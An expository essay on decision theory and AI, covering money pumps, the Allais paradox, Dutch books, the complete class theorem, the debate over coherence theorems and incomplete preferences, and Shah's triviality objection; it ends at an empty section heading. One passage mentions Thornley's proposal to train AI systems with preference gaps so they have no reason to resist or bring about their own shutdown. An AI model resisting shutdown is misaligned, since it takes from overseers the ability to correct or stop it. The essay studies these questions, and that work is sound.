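Most people prefer A, a certain $24,000, to B, a 33/34 chance of $27,000. But most choose B when A is a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 and B is a 33 per cent chance of $27,000. The second choice is equivalent to a 34 per cent chance of facing the first, with nothing otherwise, so the independence axiom requires the same choice both times. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A the first time means that u($24,000) is greater than 33/34 × u($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000), so A should win the second time as well. Caution about money can't explain the usual answers, because no assignment of utilities to the two prizes fits them. Allais thought that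 the choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong, on the view that certainty is worth something in itself.

To turn the choices into a money pump, suppose a switch has two settings, A and B, and starts at A. At noon the operator rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, at 12:05, the player gets $24,000 if the switch is at A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is at B.

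- Before noon, the player faces the second choice, and pays a penny to move the switch to B.
- The die shows 12.
- The player now faces the first choice, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

The player has spent two cents, and the switch is back where it started. If the die had shown 80, the player would have spent one cent and won nothing. Leaving the switch alone would have been cheaper in both cases.

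A player with foresight wouldn't pay the first penny, knowing that the switch would only go back to A. In Gustafsson's version, even a player with foresight pays. The switch starts at B, and before the roll the operator offers to lock it there for a penny. If the player declines and the die shows 34 or less, the operator will offer to move the switch to A for free, and the player will accept. Declining the lock therefore gives the player a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. The player prefers a 33 per cent chance of $27,000, even minus a penny, and so pays for the lock. The player could have had the same gamble and kept the penny by declining both offers.

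Allais's original gambles had prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs and were more complicated, and people can make the usual choices in them without strictly violating the version of independence that this pump supports. For these gambles, Gustafsson reuses the idea behind the raffle. A coin toss decides which of two gambles the player holds, and the player would then pay a double fee to swap either one. Swapping whichever gamble comes up leaves the overall chances of each prize unchanged, so the player pays a single fee in advance to avoid the swap.

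### Sticking to the plan

The player can also keep the penny by deciding before the roll to leave the switch at B, and then sticking to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen is its best-known defender. It also protects the candidate, who can plan to refuse all of the dean's offers and keep A.

Gustafsson objects that once the die has shown 12, the player prefers $24,000 for certain. If the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the player cares about, keeping to the plan means taking the worse option for no reason. The plan might instead change the player's preferences so that B looks better, but then the player has escaped the pump by giving up the preferences it was meant to discredit. Or the plan might make it impossible to move the switch. In that case the player could lock the switch for free, and the operator can redesign the game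 so that locking it costs something.

A resolute player could reply that keeping to a plan is itself worth caring about. An example by the economist Mark Machina shows how the past can seem to matter in this way. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. When the coin lands heads, she wants Abigail to have the treat and wouldn't consider tossing again. Gustafsson attributes this to her caring about fairness, which makes Abigail getting the treat fairly a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. He sees nothing similar to care about in having once made a plan. We also can't count every such detail as part of an outcome, because then any series of choices would satisfy the axioms.

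I find these objections more persuasive about rationality than about AI, because a developer has little reason to mind if leaving the switch at B at one minute past noon counts as irrational.

It has kept the penny and the gamble the player wanted. The pump gives a system that reconsiders at every step a reason either to drop the Allais preferences or to stop reconsidering, but no reason to choose one over the other. A system that stops reconsidering avoids the loss, but no utility function over sums of money describes it, because it takes A when offered the first choice on its own and B when the same choice comes up as part of a plan.

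### Paying to remove a tiny risk

Nobody has found a money pump that leads to a sure loss for violating continuity. The closest case is an assistant with an absolute priority, such as obeying a shutdown request, which will pay a penny to remove any risk of violating that priority, however small.

If the risk is one in a trillion, whoever collects the penny has almost certainly given nothing for it, since the assistant would very probably have obeyed anyway. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, but concedes that a rule against such payments may be less plausible than a rule against sure losses. He also concedes that some preferences violate continuity even though no pump can force a sure loss on an agent who has them. In the opposite case, an agent pays a fixed sum for the tiniest chance of some supreme good. If the good is infinitely better than the alternative, the agent should be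 willing to pay any finite sum for that chance, which Gustafsson thinks is fanatical.

Bales doubts that capable AI would avoid this behaviour. A system designed to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay to reduce any chance of it. The system still wouldn't be easy to exploit, because a swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would have to convince it that there was no better use for the money, even allowing for the chance that the promise was a lie. Bales concludes that the Exploitability premise, which covers all four axioms, is unsupported. Continuity then no longer follows from the avoidance of sure losses, though one can still assume it to keep the model simple, or do without it and use a ranked list of utility functions.

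### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Inconsistent beliefs can lead to sure losses through a Dutch book, just as inconsistent preferences can through a money pump. Suppose an assistant thinks that a flight is 60 per cent likely to be on time and also 60 per cent likely to be late. It will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the flight is on time, and 60p for one that returns £1 if the flight is late. A bookmaker who sells it both bets takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whether the flight is on time or late. According to the Dutch book theorem, an agent is open to a guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. A companion result extends this to agents that revise their beliefs incorrectly when they learn something new.

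Both results assume that agents bet at the odds they believe in. Abram Demski objects in *Complete Class* (2018) that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it. The results also don't constrain preferences, so they don't rule out the Allais choices, which someone may make while having flawless beliefs about the die.

Demski prefers the complete class theorem, which needs no bookmaker and instead compares an agent's policy with other policies the agent could have adopted. The original result comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), which studies statistical procedures whose risk, or expected loss from error, depends on an unknown fact. Some of these procedures minimise the expected risk for some assignment of probabilities to the possible facts. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any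 procedure outside this class there is one inside it that does at least as well whatever the truth is.

Demski illustrates the idea with two possible worlds and four actions. All the others dominate one of the actions, so we can leave it out and think of the remaining three as ways to pack for a trip:

| Packing | Score if it rains | Score if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Thin jacket | 2 | 2 |
| Rain gear | 10 | 1 |
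| Summer clothes | 1 | 10 |

Neither the rain gear nor the summer clothes beats the thin jacket in both kinds of weather. But the jacket is not the best choice at any probability of rain, because one of the other two always has an expected score of at least 5.5. The theorem therefore implies that some policy dominates the jacket. Tossing a coin between the rain gear and the summer clothes does so, with an expected score of 5.5 whether it rains or stays dry.

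The general proof is geometric. We plot each policy as a point, with its score in the rain on one axis and its score in dry weather on the other. An agent can also reach any point between two policies by choosing between them at random. A policy that nothing dominates lies on the outer edge of the region these points form, and we can draw a straight line that touches the region there without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives a rate of exchange between the two scores, which we can read as the ratio of the probabilities of rain and dry weather. For the coin toss, the line weights the two scores equally, as if the chance of rain were 50 per cent.

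The theorem derives probabilities, but it assumes that the agent already has a score for each action in each world and that the average is the right way to value a coin toss. Demski sketches a version that derives the scores from a ranking of actions within each world and replaces the independence axiom with the ban on dominated policies. That version still needs a complete ranking. The theorem's weights don't have to represent beliefs. If we replace the two worlds with two people, the same proof shows how a group must weigh its members' interests to avoid decisions that could be improved for everyone.

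### Whether coherence theorems exist

The argument from exploitation depends on a theorem that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker aren't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem is only about beliefs, and the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps are about preferences, but they are arguments whose premises one can reasonably reject, and Gustafsson uses them to show what is rational, not what advanced AI will do.

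Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, the derivation goes wrong because Omohundro overlooked completeness. An agent that refuses to drive in circles has preferences without cycles, but it doesn't follow, as Omohundro thought, that the preferences are transitive or that they rank everything from worst to best. When fares are equal, the assistant that ignores differences of less than ten minutes has no cycle and still violates transitivity. An agent can also avoid cycles by leaving many options unranked. Thornley adds that Omohundro overlooked continuity, and that to obtain independence he simplified an argument that assumes all the other axioms.

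Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One commenter called his title straightforwardly wrong, because the theorems he discusses exist and have to do with coherence. Yudkowsky had used the term for a loose family of results, each showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour are consistent in a corresponding way. The Dutch book theorem clearly belongs to that family. Thornley answers that people may use the term this way, but then the existence of coherence theorems doesn't establish that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

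Another commenter offered a small theorem as a counterexample. It assumes that an agent has a price for every possible swap, positive if it would pay and negative if it would want payment, and that no round trip costs it money. If the agent would pay to change from the overnight flight to the one-stop, and from the one-stop to the direct flight, it must want payment to change from the direct flight back to the overnight one. The theorem derives a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps, but it also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap has already compared every pair of options.

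A stronger reply is that many theorems with different starting points lead to expected utility, and that no rival theory has comparable support. This is good evidence that expected utility is special among theories in which agents rank every option. It is much weaker evidence that agents will rank every option. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker, and the complete class theorem, all assume that they do, so more theorems with the same assumption wouldn't strengthen that evidence.

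Other results derive expected utility without mentioning losses. The economist Peter Hammond did so in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), starting from how an agent behaves in decision trees. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) proves that agents maximise expected utility exactly when they meet two conditions. The first is that their choices depend only on which lotteries are available. The second applies when they appoint a successor to face an unknown situation and one of the candidates chooses as they do. Their appointment must then give the same results as appointing that candidate.

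Someone with the Allais preferences fails the second condition. Before the die roll, this person would rather hand the switch to a successor who will leave it at B, but if they kept the switch, they would move it to A after the roll. A resolute chooser fails the first condition, because an earlier plan affects the choice. The theorem doesn't show that either of them must lose anything, so it doesn't answer Thornley's objection. It does show what an agent has to give up to escape the conclusion.

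The two sides largely agree about what each result assumes and proves, and whether to call any of them a coherence theorem is a question of wording. They disagree in substance about whether avoiding losses would push an agent towards complete preferences. Yudkowsky argues that a trader can swap unranked goods in whatever direction completes a cycle, since the agent has no preference against the swap. The complete class theorem would then supply the rest of his argument. Thornley replies that the agent can remember what it has turned down and refuse anything worse.

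## Preferences that leave some options unranked

An assistant that leaves some flights unranked violates the completeness axiom, so no single utility function can describe its preferences, even if the rest of them are perfectly consistent. If such an assistant can avoid losses without completing its ranking, the argument from exploitation fails to establish completeness. This also weakens the argument for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness.

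Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called the completeness axiom "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought other axioms were also inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found this one hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

### Gaps and indifference

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. Its preferences can therefore be incomplete even if, when forced to choose, it sometimes takes one option and sometimes the other. If you regard two pots of ten dollar bills as equally good, one more bill in either pot would settle the choice. But you might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none if somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

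Suppose someone has no preference between an egg and an album. If they considered the two exactly equally good, they would choose the egg once it came with a dollar. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap, which means that they neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good, and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. Philosophers call this way of detecting a gap the small-improvement test.

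The test shows that two options are unranked only if the agent's preferences are otherwise consistent. The assistant that ignored differences of less than ten minutes was indifferent between a flight of 2 hours 16 minutes and one of 2 hours 8 minutes. If the slower flight is shortened to 2 hours, the assistant counts the change as an improvement but is still indifferent between the two flights. It has ranked every pair, but its preferences violate transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness.

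To run the test on software, we could offer a system the same two flights many times, then take £1 off one and see whether how often it chooses each flight changes. We would also have to check that it reliably chooses the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, because a system that always ignores a £1 difference would give the same result as one that leaves the two flights unranked.

Gaps in preferences also affect how AI systems learn what people want. Developers often train language models by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, without letting them reply that the answers can't be compared. A person who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person's choices will appear irrational when a system learns from them, even if the only problem is that the question didn't allow that reply.

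### Utility functions that must all agree

Suppose an assistant comparing flights knows that an hour of a traveller's time is worth between £20 and £40, and has no basis for a more exact figure. It can still work out each flight's total cost at both ends of the range.

| Flight | Total at £20 an hour | Total at £40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | £280 | £320 |
| One-stop | £250 | £350 |
| Overnight | £310 | £530 |

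The overnight flight comes last at both rates and at every rate in between, so the assistant ranks it below the other two. The one-stop is better at the lower rate and the direct flight is better at the higher rate, so the assistant leaves those two unranked. Taking £10 off the direct fare doesn't change this, because the one-stop is still £20 cheaper at the lower rate. The airline would have to take off £30 in total for the assistant to rank the direct flight first.

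Each hourly rate corresponds to a utility function, and the assistant follows these functions only where they agree. In general, an agent of this kind regards X as at least as good as Y when every function in some set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. It strictly prefers X if at least one of the functions also gives X a higher expected utility. If one function gives X a higher expected utility and another gives Y a higher one, the agent leaves X and Y unranked, which is a gap in its preferences.

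Economists have proved versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for agents who leave some options unranked, and Lederman lists twenty works in this tradition. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. Robert Nau (2006) extended the approach to agents whose probabilities are unsettled as well as their utilities.

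Two functions are enough to see how this works. Take an assistant that scores flights for speed and for price and has no exchange rate between the two. Writing the speed score first, let

- A = (3, 1), a direct flight;
- B = (1, 3), an overnight flight;
- A− = (2, 1), the same direct flight with an hour's delay.

The assistant prefers A to A−, because A is faster and costs the same. It has a gap between A and B, and another between A− and B. Improving A− to A therefore doesn't make the assistant prefer it to B, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is used to detect.

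These scores also show why continuity has to change. The earlier version of the axiom required that for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. A, at (3, 1), ranks between a perfect flight at (4, 4) and a terrible one at (0, 0), but every mixture of these has equal scores for speed and price, so none is exactly as good as A. The version that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used requires only that if one lottery stays at least as good as another while both change gradually, it is still at least as good when they reach their limits.

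### A loss the preferences permit

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. The assistant starts with A and knows that two offers are coming:

1. It can swap A for B.
2. If it does, it can then swap B for A−.

The assistant has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it ends up with the delayed direct flight when it could have kept the punctual one.

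This money pump is weaker than the dean's. At each step, the candidate with cyclic preferences preferred the new contract to the old one, so refusing would have meant going against a preference. The assistant's preferences allow it to make both swaps and end up worse off, but it could refuse either swap without going against them.

Gustafsson still finds the money-pump argument for completeness compelling. His book adds principles of precaution to get from a loss the agent might incur to one it can't avoid. Roughly, an agent should stay out of a situation that could leave it worse off and couldn't leave it better off. Swapping A for B creates such a situation, because the assistant might then swap B for A− and can't reach anything it prefers to A. A natural objection is that the assistant controls the second swap and can decline A− after accepting B, so the only risk is its own carelessness.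 In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is to predict behaviour. For that purpose, it matters less whether an agent's preferences force it to make both swaps or only permit it to. An assistant that tosses a coin whenever two options are unranked will make both swaps a quarter of the time, and its developers will want to stop this whether or not it is irrational. But they could do so by changing how the assistant chooses between unranked options, without giving it a complete ranking.

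### A committee with vetoes

The assistant could instead keep what it has unless it prefers the alternative. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explored this rule in *Why Subagents?*, where he compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee that acts only by unanimous agreement. Each member is a subagent, a part of the system with its own preferences. The assistant's two scores would represent two members, one who cares about speed and one who cares about price. The price member would veto a swap from B to A, and the speed member would veto the reverse.

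Wentworth showed that for any preferences over a finite list of options that contain no cycles, a large enough committee with vetoes can have exactly those preferences. Such a committee won't pay for a series of swaps that brings it back to where it started, because each swap must leave at least one member better off and none worse off. But no utility function describes the committee's preferences if they have gaps such as the one between A and B.

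Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders swap goods only when neither side loses, and no outsider can exploit the market as a whole. But two market states may differ only in how wealth is divided between the traders, and the traders will never agree to move from one to the other. What the market does next therefore depends on how it reached its present state. Wentworth suggested that people might work similarly, with several internal parties that negotiate over what to do.

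The committee avoids Chang's pump by refusing the first swap, but it does badly if we reverse the order of the flights. Suppose it starts with A−, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A. The speed member vetoes the first swap, so the committee is left with A−, the delayed flight. Two swaps would have given it A, the punctual flight, which the speed member prefers and the price member doesn't mind.

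### Trading away the vetoes

Four years later, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argued that the committee would not stay as it was, because its members gain by signing contracts with each other until the committee's preferences are complete. Whether gaps in preferences last had become a practical question, because Thornley had proposed training AI systems to have such gaps so that they would have no reason to resist or bring about their own shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* develops this idea.

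In their example, John and David share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Sometimes somebody offers John and David a different pizza for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from one to the other through anchovy, because John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agreed to drop these two vetoes, their joint ranking would be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

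Dropping both vetoes might leave one of them worse off. Suppose they start with mushroom on four of eight evenings and with anchovy on the other four. Each evening they get one offer, and offers of pepperoni are three times as common as offers of anchovy. The table gives the average results.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 15 |
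| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| John drops his; David has a one-in-three chance of dropping his | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 |

If both drop their vetoes, David loses a point because too much anchovy is replaced by pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots when the contract is signed, with a one-in-three chance that David has to give up his veto. The expected amount of anchovy then stays the same. The only change is that one mushroom pizza becomes pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

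The argument applies to what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences, in which an agent prefers one option (A) to another (A−) but has no preference between a third (B) and either of them. If there is no such trio, the options fall into groups that the agent ranks as wholes, and numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. An agent that keeps removing strong incompleteness therefore ends up maximising utility. In a market, someone who spotted unsigned contracts of this kind could arrange them and earn a share of the gains.

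Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The members look ahead when they sign the contract, but trade as if each offer were the last. They might also disagree about which offers are likely. Then there may be no odds that both would accept, and bargaining can break down. The gain also depends on which trades are possible. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John for dropping his veto.

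### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley blames the committee's losses on its veto rule rather than on the gaps in its preferences. An agent with the same gaps could follow a different rule. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, the agent considers every available sequence of trades and discards any whose result is worse than another's on some utility function and better on none. It may then choose arbitrarily among the rest. If the assistant starts with A, it discards the plan of making both swaps, which would leave it with A−. In the reversed case, it starts with A− and discards the plan of keeping it, because it could reach A. John and David would trade mushroom for anchovy if they knew they would then be offered pepperoni, so they wouldn't need a contract.

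In Chang's pump, the rule amounts to never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. After giving up A, the assistant won't accept A−. Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. If the policy did force the agent to take E when it preferred an available option D, the policy must have excluded D for being worse than something the agent had turned down. E is worse than D, so E is also worse than that earlier option. Every available option would then be worse than what the agent gave up, and an agent with foresight would have avoided that situation.

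This gives gaps in preferences an advantage over the other violations. A candidate with cyclic preferences, or a player with the Allais preferences, can also avoid losses by sticking to a plan, but the plan will at some point require taking a less preferred option. The assistant's plan only settles choices between options it hasn't ranked.

Foresight is a large assumption, so Thornley considers agents with and without it. If the agent sees the offers coming, the Caprice Rule protects it. If it doesn't, it may miss out on A, but it doesn't know that A was available, so the loss gives it no reason to revise its preferences. The weak point in this argument is that somebody else may notice the loss. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could shape the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Thornley grants this, but replies that it differs from the traditional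 argument, in which the agent itself recognises that only a utility maximiser avoids dominated strategies. Designers who want an agent with preference gaps can also choose to preserve them.

Completing the preferences might not help the designer. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B without looking ahead. Half the time, choosing B would later let it swap B for an improved A. The other half, choosing A would later let it swap A for an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing the improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for any p. A fixed preference for A or B reduces the losses only if the designer expects one situation more often than the other.

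### Offers that may never come

Wentworth objected that an agent in the real world rarely knows which trades it will be offered. For example, John and David have to decide about the anchovy pizza before they know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni.

Thornley responds by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the assistant holds A−, can swap it for B, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will then be able to swap B for A, which it would do. Accepting B gives it a 10 per cent chance of A and a 90 per cent chance of B, with expected scores of (1.2, 2.8). This lottery is worse than A− for speed and better for price, so the assistant has a gap between the two and may keep A−. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected scores would be (2, 2), and it would have to accept B.

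Keeping A− can still look like a mistake in the 10 per cent case. By accepting B, the assistant would either get A, which it prefers to A−, or be left with B, which it doesn't consider worse. This suggests a rule that one lottery is preferable to another if it sometimes turns out better and never turns out worse, where unranked outcomes count as neither better nor worse. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule produces cycles, using an example of three tickets whose results depend on the roll of a die.

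| Ticket | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A− |
| Second | A− | A | B |
| Third | B | A− | A |

If the die shows 1 or 2, the first ticket gives a better flight than the second. For any other number there is a gap, meaning the agent ranks neither flight above the other. The rule therefore prefers the first ticket to the second, and it also prefers the second to the third and the third to the first, even though all three tickets give a one-in-three chance of each flight. An agent with gaps does better to reject the rule, and it may then keep A− when the chance of A is small.

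### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's argument covers known offers and transitive preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves results for a wider class of agents and decisions. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. Chang's pump threatens only opportunism.

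The agents in these theorems don't need transitive preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that there be no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. This condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, allows some pairs of options to be unranked but rules out the preferences of the assistant that ignored differences of less than ten minutes. It holds exactly when the missing comparisons can be filled in to give a complete, transitive ranking.

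Bradley also proposed a choice rule called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another available one, then eliminates any option it regards as equally good as one already eliminated. Petersen proves that when there is no uncertainty, an agent with these preferences can follow this rule without foresight and still be unexploitable.

To make the agent opportunistic as well, Petersen adds a memory. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that another plan dominated earlier. After the assistant has swapped A for B, keeping B and moving to A− are both acceptable, since it has no preference between them. But moving to A− was a worse plan than keeping A when the assistant started, so the rule excludes it. The agent uses its memory only to choose between plans that its current preferences already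 allow.

How far the guarantee extends depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent that picks the best-looking plan at each step, without asking whether it will follow it, is opportunistic under certainty. It is also opportunistic under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- An agent that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them doesn't need this restriction. Ordinary Strong Maximality isn't enough for such an agent, even under certainty, but the dynamic version is.
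- A resolute agent, which picks a plan and follows it, is safe by construction.

These theorems counter the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves lead to dominated strategies. They don't show that capable systems will have incomplete preferences, or that training would produce this rule rather than a complete ranking.

### Whether the agent ends up complete anyway

An agent that remembers what it has turned down may come to behave as if it had ranked everything. Once the assistant has swapped A for B, it reliably refuses A−, as it would if it preferred B to A−. After enough choices, few options might be left open. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

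His first reply applies to agents that know what they might face. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach. But it could have set off the other way, so this doesn't mean that it has come to prefer hay to water. Similarly, the assistant refused A− as part of a plan it picked arbitrarily from several acceptable ones.

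The reply doesn't work for an agent that meets options it hadn't thought of. Suppose the assistant knows only about A and B and picks B, expecting no further offers. The airline then offers A−. The assistant has no preference between A− and B, but it must refuse A− to avoid ending up with something worse than A, so its earlier decision narrows its options.

Petersen proves limits on how far this narrowing can go when the decisions involve no chance events. If new choices lead only to options the agent already knew about, no narrowing occurs. If new options appear, the agent can still choose arbitrarily between options it can't compare, as long as nothing dominates any of them. Suppose also that the options divide into classes, so that the agent can compare any two within a class but none across classes. Then at least as many options stay open as there are classes. For example, if A and A−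 are in one class and B is in another, the choice between A and B always stays open.

The bound based on classes applies only when the options divide into separate classes, which is a restrictive condition. Adding a perfect flight at (4, 4) violates it, because the assistant can compare that flight with both A and B but can't compare A with B. The pizzas don't meet it either, because both John and David rank sausage above everything else.

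Wentworth made a more basic objection in the discussion of Petersen's results. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought it made little difference that nobody knew beforehand which preferences those would be. People who want an agent with incomplete preferences want the incompleteness to affect its behavior, and Wentworth thought Petersen's agent would behave as if its preferences were complete from the first moment. Petersen replied that an agent offered A, B and an improved version of A might pick B, then pick the improved A when offered the same three again, and that no strict preference for B fits both choices.

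Thornley gives a similar example: an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines to swap A for an improved B. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it should have accepted the improved B. But a critic pointed out that an agent that wanted A all along could have made the same trades, because a utility maximiser need not take the shortest route to its goal.

Both sides have a point because they are looking at different evidence. A single sequence of choices that avoids dominated results will often fit some utility function. But if we restart an agent many times with the same offers, one with gaps in its preferences may choose differently each time, even after one option is slightly improved. A utility maximiser would not keep varying after that improvement. Whether this difference matters depends on whether we care about one long run or about how the agent would have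 acted in others.

An agent with gaps can avoid losses without completing its preferences, but Thornley also concedes that it may not mind completing them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer Y, it would make choices that it now considers worse. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason. If it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it doesn't now consider worse than Y.

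### Preferring a lottery to all its prizes

Another difficulty arises even without a series of trades. Suppose the assistant holds C, a one-stop flight that scores (1.5, 1.5). It has a gap between C and A, because A is faster but more expensive, and another between C and B, because B is cheaper but slower. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (2, 2). Both utility functions rank the toss above C, so the assistant will give up C for the toss, even though it prefers neither A nor B to C.

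Lederman finds this hard to accept. In his example, a consumer has no preference for or against either of two trades: gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin toss between the trades brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would like, but the consumer will receive only one of the trades. Lederman proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

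Negative Dominance rules out preferring one lottery to another when no outcome of the first is better than any outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this axiom under any plausible theory, because every outcome of the second lottery is then at least as good as every outcome of the first. This inference fails for incomplete preferences, since the outcomes may be unranked. Lederman proves that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence, given some other plausible conditions. Agents described by a set of utility functions satisfy independence, so they must violate Negative Dominance. Lederman also constructs a consistent theory that allows incomplete preferences and keeps Negative Dominance but weakens independence.

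Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation in proportion to their amount could sensibly prefer the first job to the toss, because it offers more of both than the toss does on average, without preferring it to either of the other two jobs. They think Negative Dominance puts too much weight on whether one outcome is better than another overall and leaves out the reasons for and against each.

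Those who keep Negative Dominance may have to reject gaps in the ranking. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) combines a weak version of Negative Dominance with the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many kinds of incompleteness in what is good for a person or morally good.

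None of this restores the argument from exploitation. If the assistant pays a penny to exchange C for the coin toss, it ends up with either A or B, minus the penny, and it doesn't consider either result worse than keeping C. Some philosophers find this choice unreasonable, but it isn't a sure loss.

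## What it rules out to say that a system maximises utility

If a capable system satisfies all four axioms, some utility function describes its choices. Bales rejects Informativeness, the premise that knowing this helps people predict what the system will do, because every possible behaviour fits some utility function.

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) is the best-known statement of this triviality objection. A system's history is everything it observes and does, in order. For any system, we can list what it would do in every situation, then give a utility of 1 to each history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history. The system always gets 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility.

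Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. If it can twitch or keep still at each of three steps, there are eight possible histories. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to the history with three twitches and 0 to the other seven. The robot maximises this function and nobody can exploit the robot, but the function adds nothing to a list of the robot's movements.

We can't even conclude that the robot is trying to twitch as much as possible. Suppose somebody will cut its power after the third step unless it spends one step blocking the switch. A system that maximised the number of twitches would block the switch, losing one twitch and gaining all the later ones. The robot just keeps twitching until the power goes off. It doesn't maximise the number of twitches, though it still maximises the function built from its own behaviour.

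Shah thinks the robot could even be intelligent, if it contained an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine. But then the reason to expect AI systems to have goals comes from what people build, not from the theorems about preferences.

The same construction can explain away apparent violations of the axioms, such as the seemingly circular preferences of the assistant that paid £3 to end up with its original ticket. As Bales points out about a similar case, the assistant may have preferred the one-stop flight to the overnight one at the first change, the direct flight to the one-stop at the second, and the overnight flight to the direct one at the third.

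Bales adds that the probabilities are as unconstrained as the utilities. An assistant that always books the slowest flight might want the traveller to arrive late. It might instead want an early arrival and be certain that the airline will cancel all the faster flights.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, since most of its axioms concern lotteries. But to get predictions from it, we have to limit what the utility function can depend on.

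### Only the final state counts

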